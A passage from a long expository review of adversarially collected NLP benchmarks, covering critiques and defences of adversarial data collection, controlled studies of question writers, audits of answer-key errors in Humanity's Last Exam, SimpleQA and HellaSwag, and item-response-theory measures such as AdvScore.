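In one of the paper's examples, Talmor and colleagues cited results on Adversarial NLI as evidence that language models ignore negation. In another, Bender and colleagues cited results on AFLite-filtered data to argue that language models do not understand language. These conclusions may be right, but the scores are poor evidence for them because the items were selected to be hard for models.

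Bowman concludes that absolute scores on adversarially collected tests are meaningless as measures of capability, since the same method could give even a careful person a low score. Annotators often disagree about NLI items for good reasons, so a careful person will sometimes side with the minority. A test made up only of those items would give that person a score of 0%.

That claim is convincing for the adversary model and closely related models, but too strong as a general rule. The rise from 3% to over 50% on Humanity's Last Exam reflects real progress, even if the scores don't measure how models would do on ordinary questions.

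Old results cause a similar problem. In 2021, researchers were still citing results on Jia and Liang's altered SQuAD paragraphs as evidence about current systems. The best SQuAD system in that study had an F1 of 39 on the altered items, but BERT-Base reached 64 a year later and XLNet-Base reached 69 in 2019. Bowman also looked at ten papers analyzing the weaknesses of pretrained models, all from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT.

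Bowman warns that if researchers call a system useless but its operators can see that it works, the operators may also ignore accurate warnings about its harms. Understating what systems can do also makes it harder to prepare for more capable ones. Bowman proposes that authors who report a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it.

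### The defence

Kiela and colleagues defend adversarial collection by arguing that the worst case matters more than the average case for systems that people rely on in critical settings. A test of ordinary questions may contain very few of the inputs that cause serious failures. They recommend using ordinary test sets as well, which would answer much of the criticism as long as developers report the two scores separately.

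Phang and colleagues think that using several different adversaries, as the defenders also propose, might reduce the unfairness to any single one and make rankings more stable. They note that it would cost more and would not solve the problem of disputed items. Requiring each item to fool every adversary may worsen that problem, since stricter screens tend to select a larger share of items with wrong answer keys. The adversaries as a group can also be at a disadvantage to other models.

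The defenders' other main answer is to repeat the cycle of writing and retraining. In the hate speech project on Dynabench, the model trained on all four rounds scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and did better than the models that HateCheck's creators had tested. This is encouraging because the project's own writers did not write the HateCheck items. But the project had no comparison group of writers working without a model, so training on ordinary items might have produced a similar improvement.

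Finally, defenders of adversarial construction can point out that adversarial items are hard for other models too. In 2021, Kiela and colleagues saw no dramatic differences between models on Adversarial NLI. Phang and colleagues' results partly support this, since stronger adversaries lowered scores for all models. But the models in their study had broadly similar designs and probably shared many mistakes, and all of them would have lost points on items with wrong answer keys. The lower scores therefore don't show why the tests were difficult.

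### A randomised study of question writers

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) included a control group that *Beat the AI* lacked, made up of workers who wrote questions without a model. They randomly assigned workers to try to fool the model BERT, to try to fool the model ELECTRA, or to write ordinary questions. All three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages, got nearly the same instructions and earned the same base pay of $0.75 for five questions. Workers in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

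The researchers then made three sets of questions from the passages on which somebody had fooled BERT. For each passage, they took all the questions that had fooled BERT, an equal number chosen at random from those written to fool it, and an equal number of ordinary questions. Comparing the sets separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that succeeded.

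The table shows how BERT and RoBERTa did on test questions of each type. Both were trained on the same 23,100 questions from an older dataset. The main figures are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the key, with F1 in brackets.

| Test questions | BERT, the adversary | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.5 (49.1) | 32.7 (50.1) |
| Random questions from workers trying to fool BERT | 29.6 (45.2) | 28.6 (44.5) |
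| Only questions that fooled BERT | 0.0 (17.1) | 7.3 (16.7) |

Workers trying to fool BERT wrote questions only slightly harder than ordinary ones. Nearly all of the drop in scores came from discarding the questions BERT could answer.

RoBERTa's scores fell almost as far as BERT's, although nobody had selected questions that it failed. The two models may share many weaknesses, or some of the questions may have been bad, since other workers checked only about a fifth of everything collected. RoBERTa is 7 points ahead of BERT on exact match but level with it on F1. BERT's exact-match score is zero because the selection rule, which was the same as in *Beat the AI*, kept only questions that BERT failed.

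Trying to fool a model also changed what people asked. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 in a random sample of questions from workers trying to fool BERT and 50 among those that fooled it. BERT was probably good at dates, so these workers asked about them less often, and the screen then removed many of the date questions they did write. Some workers ignored the instructions and asked about the passage as a piece of text, such as which number in it is one digit less than the largest. Checkers removed most but not all of these questions.

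### Gains on adversarial tests, losses elsewhere

Kaushik and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what models learn from each type of question. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set and tested them on AdversarialQA and on 12 reading comprehension datasets from other sources.

Training on questions written against BERT usually helped on AdversarialQA and hurt on most of the 12 other datasets. BERT did significantly better on 9 of those 12 after training on ordinary questions, by more than 10 points on 6 of them. The results for RoBERTa, again in percentages of exact matches, show where the gains and losses came from.

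| Test set | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on random questions from workers trying to fool BERT | Trained only on questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, written against RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| DROP | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 41.3 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |

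Training on questions by workers who were trying to fool BERT raised RoBERTa's score on AdversarialQA by about 9 points, and it made almost no difference whether the questions had succeeded. On SQuAD and BioASQ, training on a random sample of these questions lowered the score by only about a point, but training on only the successful ones lowered it by about 5 more. On TriviaQA and NewsQA, the random sample lowered the score, and keeping only the successful questions lowered it further. Discarding the failed attempts is therefore the worst choice for someone who wants training data.

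DROP was the main exception among the 12 datasets, but it was also collected against a model, and it includes many questions about numbers. In samples of 100 questions each, Kaushik and colleagues found 7 numerical questions among the ordinary ones, compared with 18 and 11 in the two sets written against BERT. These samples are small, but the higher counts are consistent with RoBERTa's gain.

The benefit also depended on the adversary. ELECTRA did no better on AdversarialQA after training on questions written to fool it than after training on ordinary ones. When the researchers added each new set to the 23,100 older questions, on some of the other datasets models trained with adversarial questions no longer did worse than those trained with ordinary ones.

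The choice of test can decide which training method looks better. On new test questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa got 49.2% exactly right after training on such questions and 42.9% after training on ordinary ones. On ordinary test questions, it got 67.9% after training on questions that had fooled BERT and 74.4% after training on ordinary ones.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, but defenders of adversarial collection expect its benefits to build up as models improve. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds, about one a day. (Eric Wallace had also led the Quizbowl study.) To make this affordable, they used only ten paragraphs, from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. They also reduced NLI to two labels, entailed or not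 entailed.

Three separate groups, each with about 100 to 120 workers, wrote 11,000 hypotheses per group. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers kept a hypothesis only if three out of three labels or four out of five matched. This left about 7,000 hypotheses per group.

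For a fair comparison, the researchers and five invited experts wrote 1,000 test items about the same ten paragraphs without using a model. They removed 21 items on which too many people disagreed with the answer key. People answered 93.2% of the rest correctly.

Ordinary data produced the best model for the first four rounds, but adding more of it then helped little. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data written against the updated adversary scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The model trained on data written against the unchanging adversary scored in between. The ranking was the same for ALBERT, a newer model that no one had written against, though the gaps were smaller. ALBERT scored 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data from the unchanging adversary and 85.8% with data from the updated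 one.

Wallace and colleagues think adversarial data worked better in the long run because it was more varied and complex. The hypotheses written against the updated model averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.1 for ordinary ones, and contained more distinct word pairs. Their grammar also became more complex over the rounds, while that of the other two groups stayed about the same.

They also report fewer annotation artefacts in the adversarial data. A model that saw only the hypotheses labelled 75.4% of the ordinary items correctly, compared with 69.3% of those written against the unchanging adversary and 69.7% of those written against the updated one. Part of this drop may come from the balance of labels. Always answering "not entailed" would be right 58.5% of the time on the ordinary data and 54.6% on the updated group's. The hypothesis-only model beat this baseline by 17 points on the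 ordinary data and 15 on the updated group's, a much smaller difference than in raw accuracy. Its margin was slightly lower, at 13 points, on the data written against the unchanging adversary.

An adversarial item cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues consider the extra cost worthwhile because ordinary data had stopped producing much improvement, and buying more of it would not have closed the gap.

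### Why both studies can be right

Kaushik and colleagues found that adversarial data usually hurt performance on ordinary tests. Wallace and colleagues found that it helped, but the two studies measured different things.

One difference is that Kaushik and colleagues stopped after one round. Ordinary data was also ahead in the early rounds of the longer study by Wallace and colleagues. A model may learn little about common cases from a small set of unusual items, while a large set can cover both. Wallace and colleagues had about 700 items per paragraph, whereas Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions per passage in the BERT sets. Retraining the adversary may also have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because data written against a fixed model also ended up ahead of ordinary data.

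The studies also differed in which items they kept. Wallace and colleagues trained on all the hypotheses that passed the label check, including those that had failed to fool the model. The closest match in the other study is the random sample of questions from workers trying to fool BERT. Training on that sample hurt performance much less than training on only the questions that fooled it.

The most important difference is that Wallace and colleagues tested models on new statements about the same ten paragraphs, while Kaushik and colleagues used datasets with different subjects and styles. When Wallace and colleagues also tested on HANS and on MultiNLI items from unfamiliar genres, their three final models did about equally well, and no better than the model they had started with. Twenty rounds of adversarial writing therefore made the models better at judging statements about those ten paragraphs,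 but there is no sign that it made them better at inference in general.

To settle the question, researchers would have to run many rounds of adversarial data collection on thousands of passages and test the resulting models on unrelated datasets. Even a clear success would not show that adversarial items make a good test, because items that are useful for training can still rank models misleadingly. Wallace and colleagues themselves measured progress with items that experts had written without a model in the loop.

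### Newer checks with large language models

The models in these experiments date from 2021 or earlier, and each had to learn its task from thousands of examples. Some researchers have since looked for related biases in tests of large language models, using different experiments.

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) tests whether a benchmark written by a language model favors models from the writer's own family. Models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families each generated a version, and the average advantage for the writer's own family was close to zero in all four. No family came first on its own version, but this adds little to the evidence from the averages, since it would happen by chance about a third of the time if the four families were equally good. The comparison also doesn't test the effect of choosing which items to keep based on a particular model's failures.

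*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, checks for bias from filtering. Its builders kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused to answer. Because this selects for the models' successes, any bias should make those families look safer than they are. The builders compared the five families with three models from outside them. They also compared Claude Sonnet 4, the only model used in both the filtering and the final test, with other models in its family. With only three outside models, and with some families possibly more cautious than others, such comparisons can detect only a large bias.

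Benchmark builders could also distort model rankings on purpose. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) studies rewordings of MMLU questions that keep the meaning but are intended to lower or raise one model's score while barely affecting others. The paper uses a substitute language model to generate the rewordings.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) approaches the problem from the other side, by asking which tasks to keep if a full test is too expensive to run. It describes a model's score on a selection of tasks as

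x(m) = α × y(m) + β + ε(m)

Here y(m) is model m's score on the full test. The numbers α and β are the same for every model, and α is positive, so they change the scores, but only ε(m), the part specific to each model, can change the order. A harder selection that affects all models alike lowers β, while a ranking artefact is an ε(m) that is more negative for models that resemble the adversary. A selection can therefore give misleading scores and still rank models correctly, as long as the ε(m) are small compared with the gaps between models.

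The paper recommends tasks that about half of attempts pass, because these best distinguish levels of ability. In the simplest statistical model of test items, the information from an item is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. It is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 10%, and zero when a model always fails. A screen that requires every current model to fail therefore removes the items that would best distinguish those models, although the items it keeps may distinguish later ones.

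## Audits of the answer keys

Screening for items that models get wrong tends to collect items with wrong answer keys, but finding out how many a particular benchmark contains requires reworking its items. Auditors have done this for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SimpleQA and HellaSwag. The error rates they reported range from under 4% to nearly half, mainly because they counted different things as errors.

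### Chemistry and biology questions in HLE

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the answers with published literature. About 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

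Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of HLE, or 450 questions. If 29% of them have bad answers, that is about 130 questions, or 5% of the whole exam, before counting errors in any other subject.

HLE's organisers replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which describes a review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Several experts reviewed the questions, and the question writers could respond. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%, which is close to FutureHouse's.

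The organisers give three reasons why a quick audit can go wrong. One reviewer may know something the others missed, such as a decades-old paper that supports the answer. Some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which outsiders can't confirm from the literature. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, while outside reviewers looked for an answer that would be right without the list.

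Counting every objection overstates the number of wrong answers, because it includes the reviewers' own mistakes. Letting authors respond catches such mistakes but may understate the number, because authors have a reason to defend their questions. The point about unpublished experiments is a weak defence of the exam. If outsiders can't check an answer, they can't tell a model's error from the author's. HLE's rules also required answers that experts in the field accept.

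### The organisers' estimate for the whole exam

The organisers had also run two audits before the release, each on a sample of 200 questions from all subjects. Students from leading American universities worked through the questions in full. When they flagged an error, they discussed it with the organisers and the question's author until everyone agreed.

The first audit found that questions were often imprecise if, for example, they had open-ended answers, relied on rounded numbers, or came from contributors with low acceptance rates. The organisers removed or revised similar questions and then audited a new sample. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. Because the sample had only 200 questions, the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 20%.

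HLE's organisers call this level of disagreement normal for well-known benchmarks and cite SNLI, among others. But SNLI's labellers disagreed about how to read everyday sentences, while HLE's questions were each supposed to have one unambiguous answer. If experts still dispute an answer after discussing it, the answer is wrong or the question does not meet that standard.

### How Alibaba rechecked all 2,500 questions

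Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through the entire exam. They work at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. They divided each question into the problem, the final answer and the rationale (the contributor's worked solution), and proceeded as follows:

1. Outside experts, most of them with a master's degree or a doctorate, judged whether each part was correct.
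2. Several frontier models tried each question eight times, and a model compared their answers with the key.
3. Alibaba's own experts weighed this evidence. They passed a question only if they had positive grounds to think that the problem and the answer were correct. This left 668 questions unchanged.
4. Two teams of outside experts separately proposed repairs to questions that looked fixable, without changing what each question was meant to test. Models suggested further repairs.
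5. Alibaba's experts chose or combined the proposals, which produced 1,143 repaired questions.
6. They labelled the other 689 as uncertain and noted what kind of specialist could settle each one.

The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Engineering, the humanities and the exam's "other" category together make up about 22% of HLE, so many questions may be uncertain only because the team did not try to settle them. The results therefore do not show that nearly three-quarters of HLE is faulty.

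Many of the repairs also changed only the rationale, which does not affect a model's score. Zhai and colleagues tested seven models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, and their results allow an estimate of the share of questions whose problem or answer changed. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the gain on the whole set equals the gain on the changed questions multiplied by their share of the set. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the changed questions, which implies a share of about 26% (9.95 / 38.04). The same calculation also gives about 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

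### What the repairs did to the scores

Zhai and colleagues report an average gain of 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the questions with a faulty problem or answer. The table gives their results in percentages. The last column is an estimate calculated from their other figures and the 26% share.

| Model | Whole set, before and after | Changed questions, before and after | Other questions (estimate) |
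|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 19.0 → 48.9 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 20.0 → 50.2 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 14.4 → 52.5 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 14.2 → 48.2 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 → 38.2 | 14.2 → 48.5 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 7.9 → 47.5 | 31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 → 29.0 | 8.3 → 43.1 | 24 |

Small differences in these results mean little, because some of the gains that Zhai and colleagues report in their text differ from those in their table by as much as one point, and two models have identical starting scores. The faulty questions had lowered every model's score by a similar amount, so repairing them did not change the models' ranking on the whole set. The models' stated confidence also matched their accuracy better after the repairs.

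The models did better on the repaired questions than on the others, and the difference was large for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 got 43% of the repaired questions right but about 24% of the rest. HLE's failure screen may explain this, because an easy question was unlikely to pass it unless its answer key was wrong. Correcting the key then leaves an easy question in the exam.

### An acceptance rate of exactly 1

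One of the repaired questions is about speculative decoding, a way to make a language model write faster. A small "draft" model proposes the next token (a word or part of a word), and the large "target" model checks it. The program accepts token t with probability

r = min(1, P_target(t) / P_draft(t))

P_target(t) and P_draft(t) are the probabilities the target and draft models give to the token. If the draft model gives it 40% and the target model gives it 20%, the program accepts it half the time. If the target model gives it 60% instead, the ratio is above 1, so the program always accepts it.

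One HLE question is about the expected acceptance rate in a sanity check where the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are equal for every token, so their ratio is always 1 and the program accepts every token. The correct answer is therefore exactly 1, but HLE's key listed "less than 1".

The contributor's reason was that a graphics chip uses different routines for drafting and for checking, which round numbers slightly differently. The same model might therefore give a token a probability of 40.00% in one role and 39.99% in the other, and the program would very occasionally reject it. This can happen on real hardware, but it is not a property of the algorithm. Zhai and colleagues say the contributor confused the two.

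### Did the models influence the repairs?

The auditors have a conflict of interest, since Alibaba competes with the companies whose models it tested. There is little sign that this affected the results. Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, gained 8.2 points on the whole set, within the range of the other models, and did not move up in the ranking.

Their use of model answers is a more serious concern. In the repair stage, one model saw earlier model responses and proposed a correct answer, another chose among the candidate repairs, and a model also checked the result. Zhai and colleagues say that human experts made the final decisions and that the model output was supporting evidence. But an expert who has just read a fluent solution may accept it too easily, especially on a question that takes hours to solve. If the experts replaced a wrong key with another wrong answer that models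 tend to give, scores would rise just as they would after a correct repair.

The high scores on repaired questions fit this explanation and the failure screen equally well. The method could also miss wrong keys that strong models agreed with, because a question was more likely to be rechecked if those models consistently failed it.

However, the models still got about half of the repaired questions wrong, so the experts did not simply adopt any one model's answers. Readers can also check some of the repairs, including the one on speculative decoding. A better test would have experts solve a random sample of the repaired questions without seeing any model's answer. If they agreed with the new keys about as often as the auditors did, the gains would be real.

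### SimpleQA's conflicting sources

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut OpenAI's test from 4,326 questions to 1,000. They work at Google, which builds models that compete on the test. They made most of the cuts for reasons other than wrong answers. They removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled each other, such as seven about when something happens in *South Park*, and questions whose sources were on websites that restrict AI companies' use of their content. After they also balanced the topics and types of answer, 1,218 questions remained.

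The researchers compared each answer with the original sources and with the answers of several models that could search the web. They removed 12% of the 1,218 questions, including 101 that were ambiguous or had sources supporting different answers and 44 whose numerical answers they could not confirm to within 5%. They also corrected other answers, so the share of questions with some problem was higher than 12%. For example, some keys gave a full date when the question asked only for the month and year, and others were not specific enough.

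This rate may not hold for the original test. When choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, and such questions are more likely to have wrong keys.

The original grading instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure. The answer key listed 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, so a model that answered 8,333 was marked wrong. Haas and colleagues now accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365. They allow about 1% either way for most medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, but still require an exact match for small counts.

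The effects on Gemini 2.5 Pro were modest. SimpleQA's main score is also called F1, but here it combines a model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on the questions it attempted. Gemini's score rose from 54.0 to 56.5 when the researchers removed the conflicting questions, and to 58.4 when they added the acceptable ranges. To keep the test hard, they then dropped 73 questions that all the leading models could answer, and the score fell to 55.6.

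This last step is another failure screen, but a very mild one. Since it kept 93% of the questions, it could have raised a remaining error rate of 3% to at most 3.2%.

The repeated preference for hard questions may have affected the comparison between models more. Of the 13 models tested, three scored significantly lower on the new version than on the old: GPT-4o, which had helped select the questions, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose predecessor had also helped. The selection process seems to have distorted the ranking. However, the newer Gemini models' scores did not fall significantly, although their predecessor had also helped select the questions.

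### HellaSwag's endings

Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, examined 300 HellaSwag items in 2023 and found errors in 36% of them. In an item about lacrosse, the prompt includes "People is around", and the official ending has players running "side to side of the ield". Surge AI thought one of the supposedly wrong endings was better.

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's validation set, which most people use for testing. About a third of the items come from video captions and the rest from WikiHow.

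| Problem | All items | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical prompt | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| Other endings as good as the official one | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| No plausible ending | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Wrong answer key | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

An item with an ungrammatical prompt can still have a correct key. If several endings are equally good, or none is plausible, the problem is the endings, and changing the key would not fix it.

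Claude had the official answer when it judged the items, which may have made it more likely to agree, so the 3.7% could be too low. The 21.1% is even less reliable. For a later version of the study, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the labeller, two people also labelled 100 items. They chose the same best ending 86% of the time, but their lists of equally good alternatives overlapped by only 7%. Chizhov and colleagues considered this category too subjective and left it out of further analysis.

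Repairs to HLE raised every model's score, but HellaSwag's flaws can raise or lower scores. One version of Qwen 2.5 got 92% of all items right. It got only 81% right when the official ending was incoherent, but 93% when at least one wrong ending was implausible in itself. When the researchers removed the prompt, models made the same choice 68% of the time on average. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag is a poor measure of common sense, even though most of its keys are right.

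### Comparing the error rates

| Benchmark | Items checked | What counted as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, FutureHouse audit | Chemistry and biology questions | Answer wrong or misleading according to the literature | About 29% |
| HLE, organisers' review | Biology, chemistry and health questions | Experts disagreed with the answer after review | About 18% |
| HLE, organisers' second audit | Sample of 200, after a first round of corrections | Experts disagreed with the answer | 15.4% |
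| HLE-Verified | All 2,500 questions | Any part needed repair, including the rationale | 46%, with another 28% uncertain |
| HLE-Verified | All text-only questions | Problem or answer changed | About 26% (estimate) |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,218 questions left after other cuts, with a preference for hard ones | Ambiguous question or conflicting sources | 12% removed |
| HellaSwag, 2023 audit | 300 validation items | Any error, including bad grammar | 36% |
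| HellaSwag, 2025 study | All 10,042 validation items | Wrong answer key, according to Claude | 3.7% |

The most useful comparison for HLE is between the organisers' 15.4% and the Alibaba team's 26%, since both cover all subjects and mostly concern errors that affect scores. Alibaba's figure is higher partly because its team also repaired unclear notation in questions whose answers were correct. Its experts may also have found errors that the students missed, or accepted wrong suggestions from models. The true share of wrong or disputed answers is therefore uncertain, but even the lower figure is about one in seven.

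Two tests built without a failure screen seem to have fewer errors than HLE. Gema and colleagues estimate an error rate of 6.49% for MMLU, and Chizhov and colleagues cite a finding that at least 5% of the items in GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, have serious errors. The screen may not explain the whole difference, because HLE's questions are also much harder to write and check.

### Slips and assumptions

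Some errors, such as HellaSwag's typos, are slips that the author would probably admit once someone pointed them out. In one of HLE's chemistry questions, the molecular masses were wrong, so no answer could fit the given numbers. In a physics question, the solution mixed up three kinds of energy and arrived at a negative value for one that has to be positive. In a database question, the program was not allowed to store intermediate results, but the solution ignored this condition. Faulty notation or terminology accounted for 95% of the defects that Zhai and colleagues found in the wording of computer science problems.

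Other errors come from what the creators took for granted. The contributor of the speculative decoding question was thinking of a program running on real hardware but did not say so. SimpleQA's creators assumed that every quantity has one correct value, although sources may count or round differently. HellaSwag's creators treated the real continuation of a caption as the best ending, but another ending may be just as likely. HLE's contributors sometimes wanted the most plausible option when reviewers thought the question called for an established fact.

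The audits don't show how common each kind is. Zhai and colleagues label the speculative decoding key an "incorrect answer", as they do a wrong sign in a calculation. Their figures by subject give some indication, though. Among the mathematics questions that did not pass unchanged, they judged 37% of the answers wrong and only about 4% uncertain. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they judged roughly two-thirds to three-quarters uncertain. A mathematician can usually prove that an answer is wrong, while answers in other fields may depend more on conventions or contested evidence. But the auditors may also have lacked the expertise to decide.

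Correcting a slip leaves the question as its author intended it, but an unstated assumption is harder to fix because changing the key may just replace one assumption with another. Zhai and colleagues faulted the solution and answer to the speculative decoding question but not its wording, so an engineer could still read it the way the contributor did. Haas and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a question asking for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The key is 2,111,578, but a model can now be off by more than 100,000 and still get credit.

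## Comparing models with human test-takers

RoBERTa outscored people on NewsQA, a reading test about news articles, but not on HellaSwag, even though its own score was lower on NewsQA. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model matched the answer key on 57.8% of NewsQA questions and 84.1% of HellaSwag questions, while people scored 46.5% and 95.6%. The paper lists no human score for Adversarial NLI, where RoBERTa got 50.8%, so it is hard to tell how many of the other items a careful reader would also miss.

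Most benchmarks have this gap. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models and found a human baseline in only 32.4% of them. In 2023, most of the tasks on Dynabench had no human score either, according to Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*

A human score may not be comparable with a model's. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered a random 100 items while models answered the whole test. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, those 100 were 3% of the items. People scored 89.0 and one leading model scored 92.4, but with only 100 items the human score has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could explain the difference. The human score also reflects the majority vote of five workers rather than one person's answers. On another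 SuperGLUE task, workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay is part of the reason models scored higher than people.

### Skill, difficulty and discrimination

A human score is an average, and it doesn't show why people missed an item. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, uses information about who answered each item correctly as well as how many did. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, brought it to NLP, partly because it puts people and programs on the same scale. Its two-parameter version gives the chance of a correct answer as

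p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

Here β is the test-taker's skill and θ is the item's difficulty. The item's discrimination, γ, is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with skill. A test-taker whose skill equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so a program estimates them by finding the values that best fit the record of right and wrong answers.

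*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a hard question, "Who founded Tbilisi?", with an ambiguous one, "What is a capital of Georgia?" The ambiguous question has two correct answers, Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the American state. If the answer key lists only one of them, an expert can lose the point by naming the other.

| Question | Difficulty | Discrimination | Weak player (skill −2) | Average player (skill 0) | Strong player (skill 2) | Mean |
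|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded Tbilisi? | 1 | 2 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% | 33% |
| What is a capital of Georgia? | 7 | 0.1 | 29% | 33% | 38% | 33% |

The two questions are equally hard when measured by the share of correct answers, but knowledge makes a large difference on the Tbilisi question and hardly any on the other. A benchmark builder should rewrite or drop the other question.

An item can separate strong models from weak ones without being easier for people than for models. Vania and colleagues fitted a similar formula to the answers of 18 models on 29 datasets. HellaSwag was among the three best datasets for distinguishing between the strongest models of the time. Across the 22 datasets with human scores, though, how well a dataset distinguished between these models correlated only weakly (0.21) with how far RoBERTa scored below people.

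### How AdvScore works

Sung and colleagues designed AdvScore to measure whether a dataset is harder for models than for people. The calculation goes like this:

1. People and models answer the questions, and a program estimates every test-taker's skill and every question's difficulty and discrimination.
2. The program takes the people whose skill is above the human average and calculates their mean skill. It does the same for the models.
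3. For each question, the margin μ is the chance that a person with that mean skill answers correctly, minus the chance for a model with the models' mean skill.
4. The discount δ measures disagreement among experts, meaning people at least one standard deviation above the human average. It is the mean deviation of their estimated chances of answering correctly.
5. The bonus κ rewards discrimination. The information a question gives about a test-taker is γ²p(1 − p), which adds up to γ over all levels of skill, and κ is 1 − e^(−γ).

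The score for a question is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

and the score for a dataset is the average over its questions. A positive score means that the skilled people are more likely than the skilled models to be right.

Suppose the skilled people have a mean skill of 2 and the skilled models a mean skill of 0. At those skills, their chances of answering the Tbilisi question correctly are 0.88 and 0.12, so the margin is 0.76. Two experts with skills of 2 and 3 have chances of 0.88 and 0.98, so δ is 0.05. With κ at 0.86, the score is (0.76 / 1.05) × 1.86, or about 1.35. The question about Georgia has a margin of 0.05, a δ of 0.01 and a κ of 0.10, so its score is about 0.05.

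The ambiguous question rightly gets a low score, but the discount isn't the reason, since it is smaller for this question than for the sound one. That is because the discount uses the experts' estimated chances rather than their actual answers, and the formula gives every expert nearly the same chance on an ambiguous question. The discount is also weak in general. It can remove at most a third of the score, because δ can't exceed 0.5, while the bonus can almost double the score.

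### Four datasets and ten models

Sung and colleagues applied AdvScore to four datasets. One, Trick Me, contains the questions that quiz fans wrote while watching a model's guesses. Another, FM2, contains true-or-false claims from a game based on Wikipedia. A third, Bamboogle, contains general-knowledge questions that take two steps to answer, such as who directed the highest-grossing film.

The fourth dataset, AdvQA, is their own. In 2023, five writers from the trivia community wrote 399 questions using an interface that showed them the answers of small language models. An editor and the players in eight matches weeded out bad questions, leaving 182.

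The paper reports 9,347 human responses in total, although it also gives 10,391 for Bamboogle alone. The ten models range from DPR, a 2020 retrieval system, to GPT-4 and Llama 3.

| Dataset | Margin (μ) | Disagreement (δ) | Discrimination (κ) | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Trick Me | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

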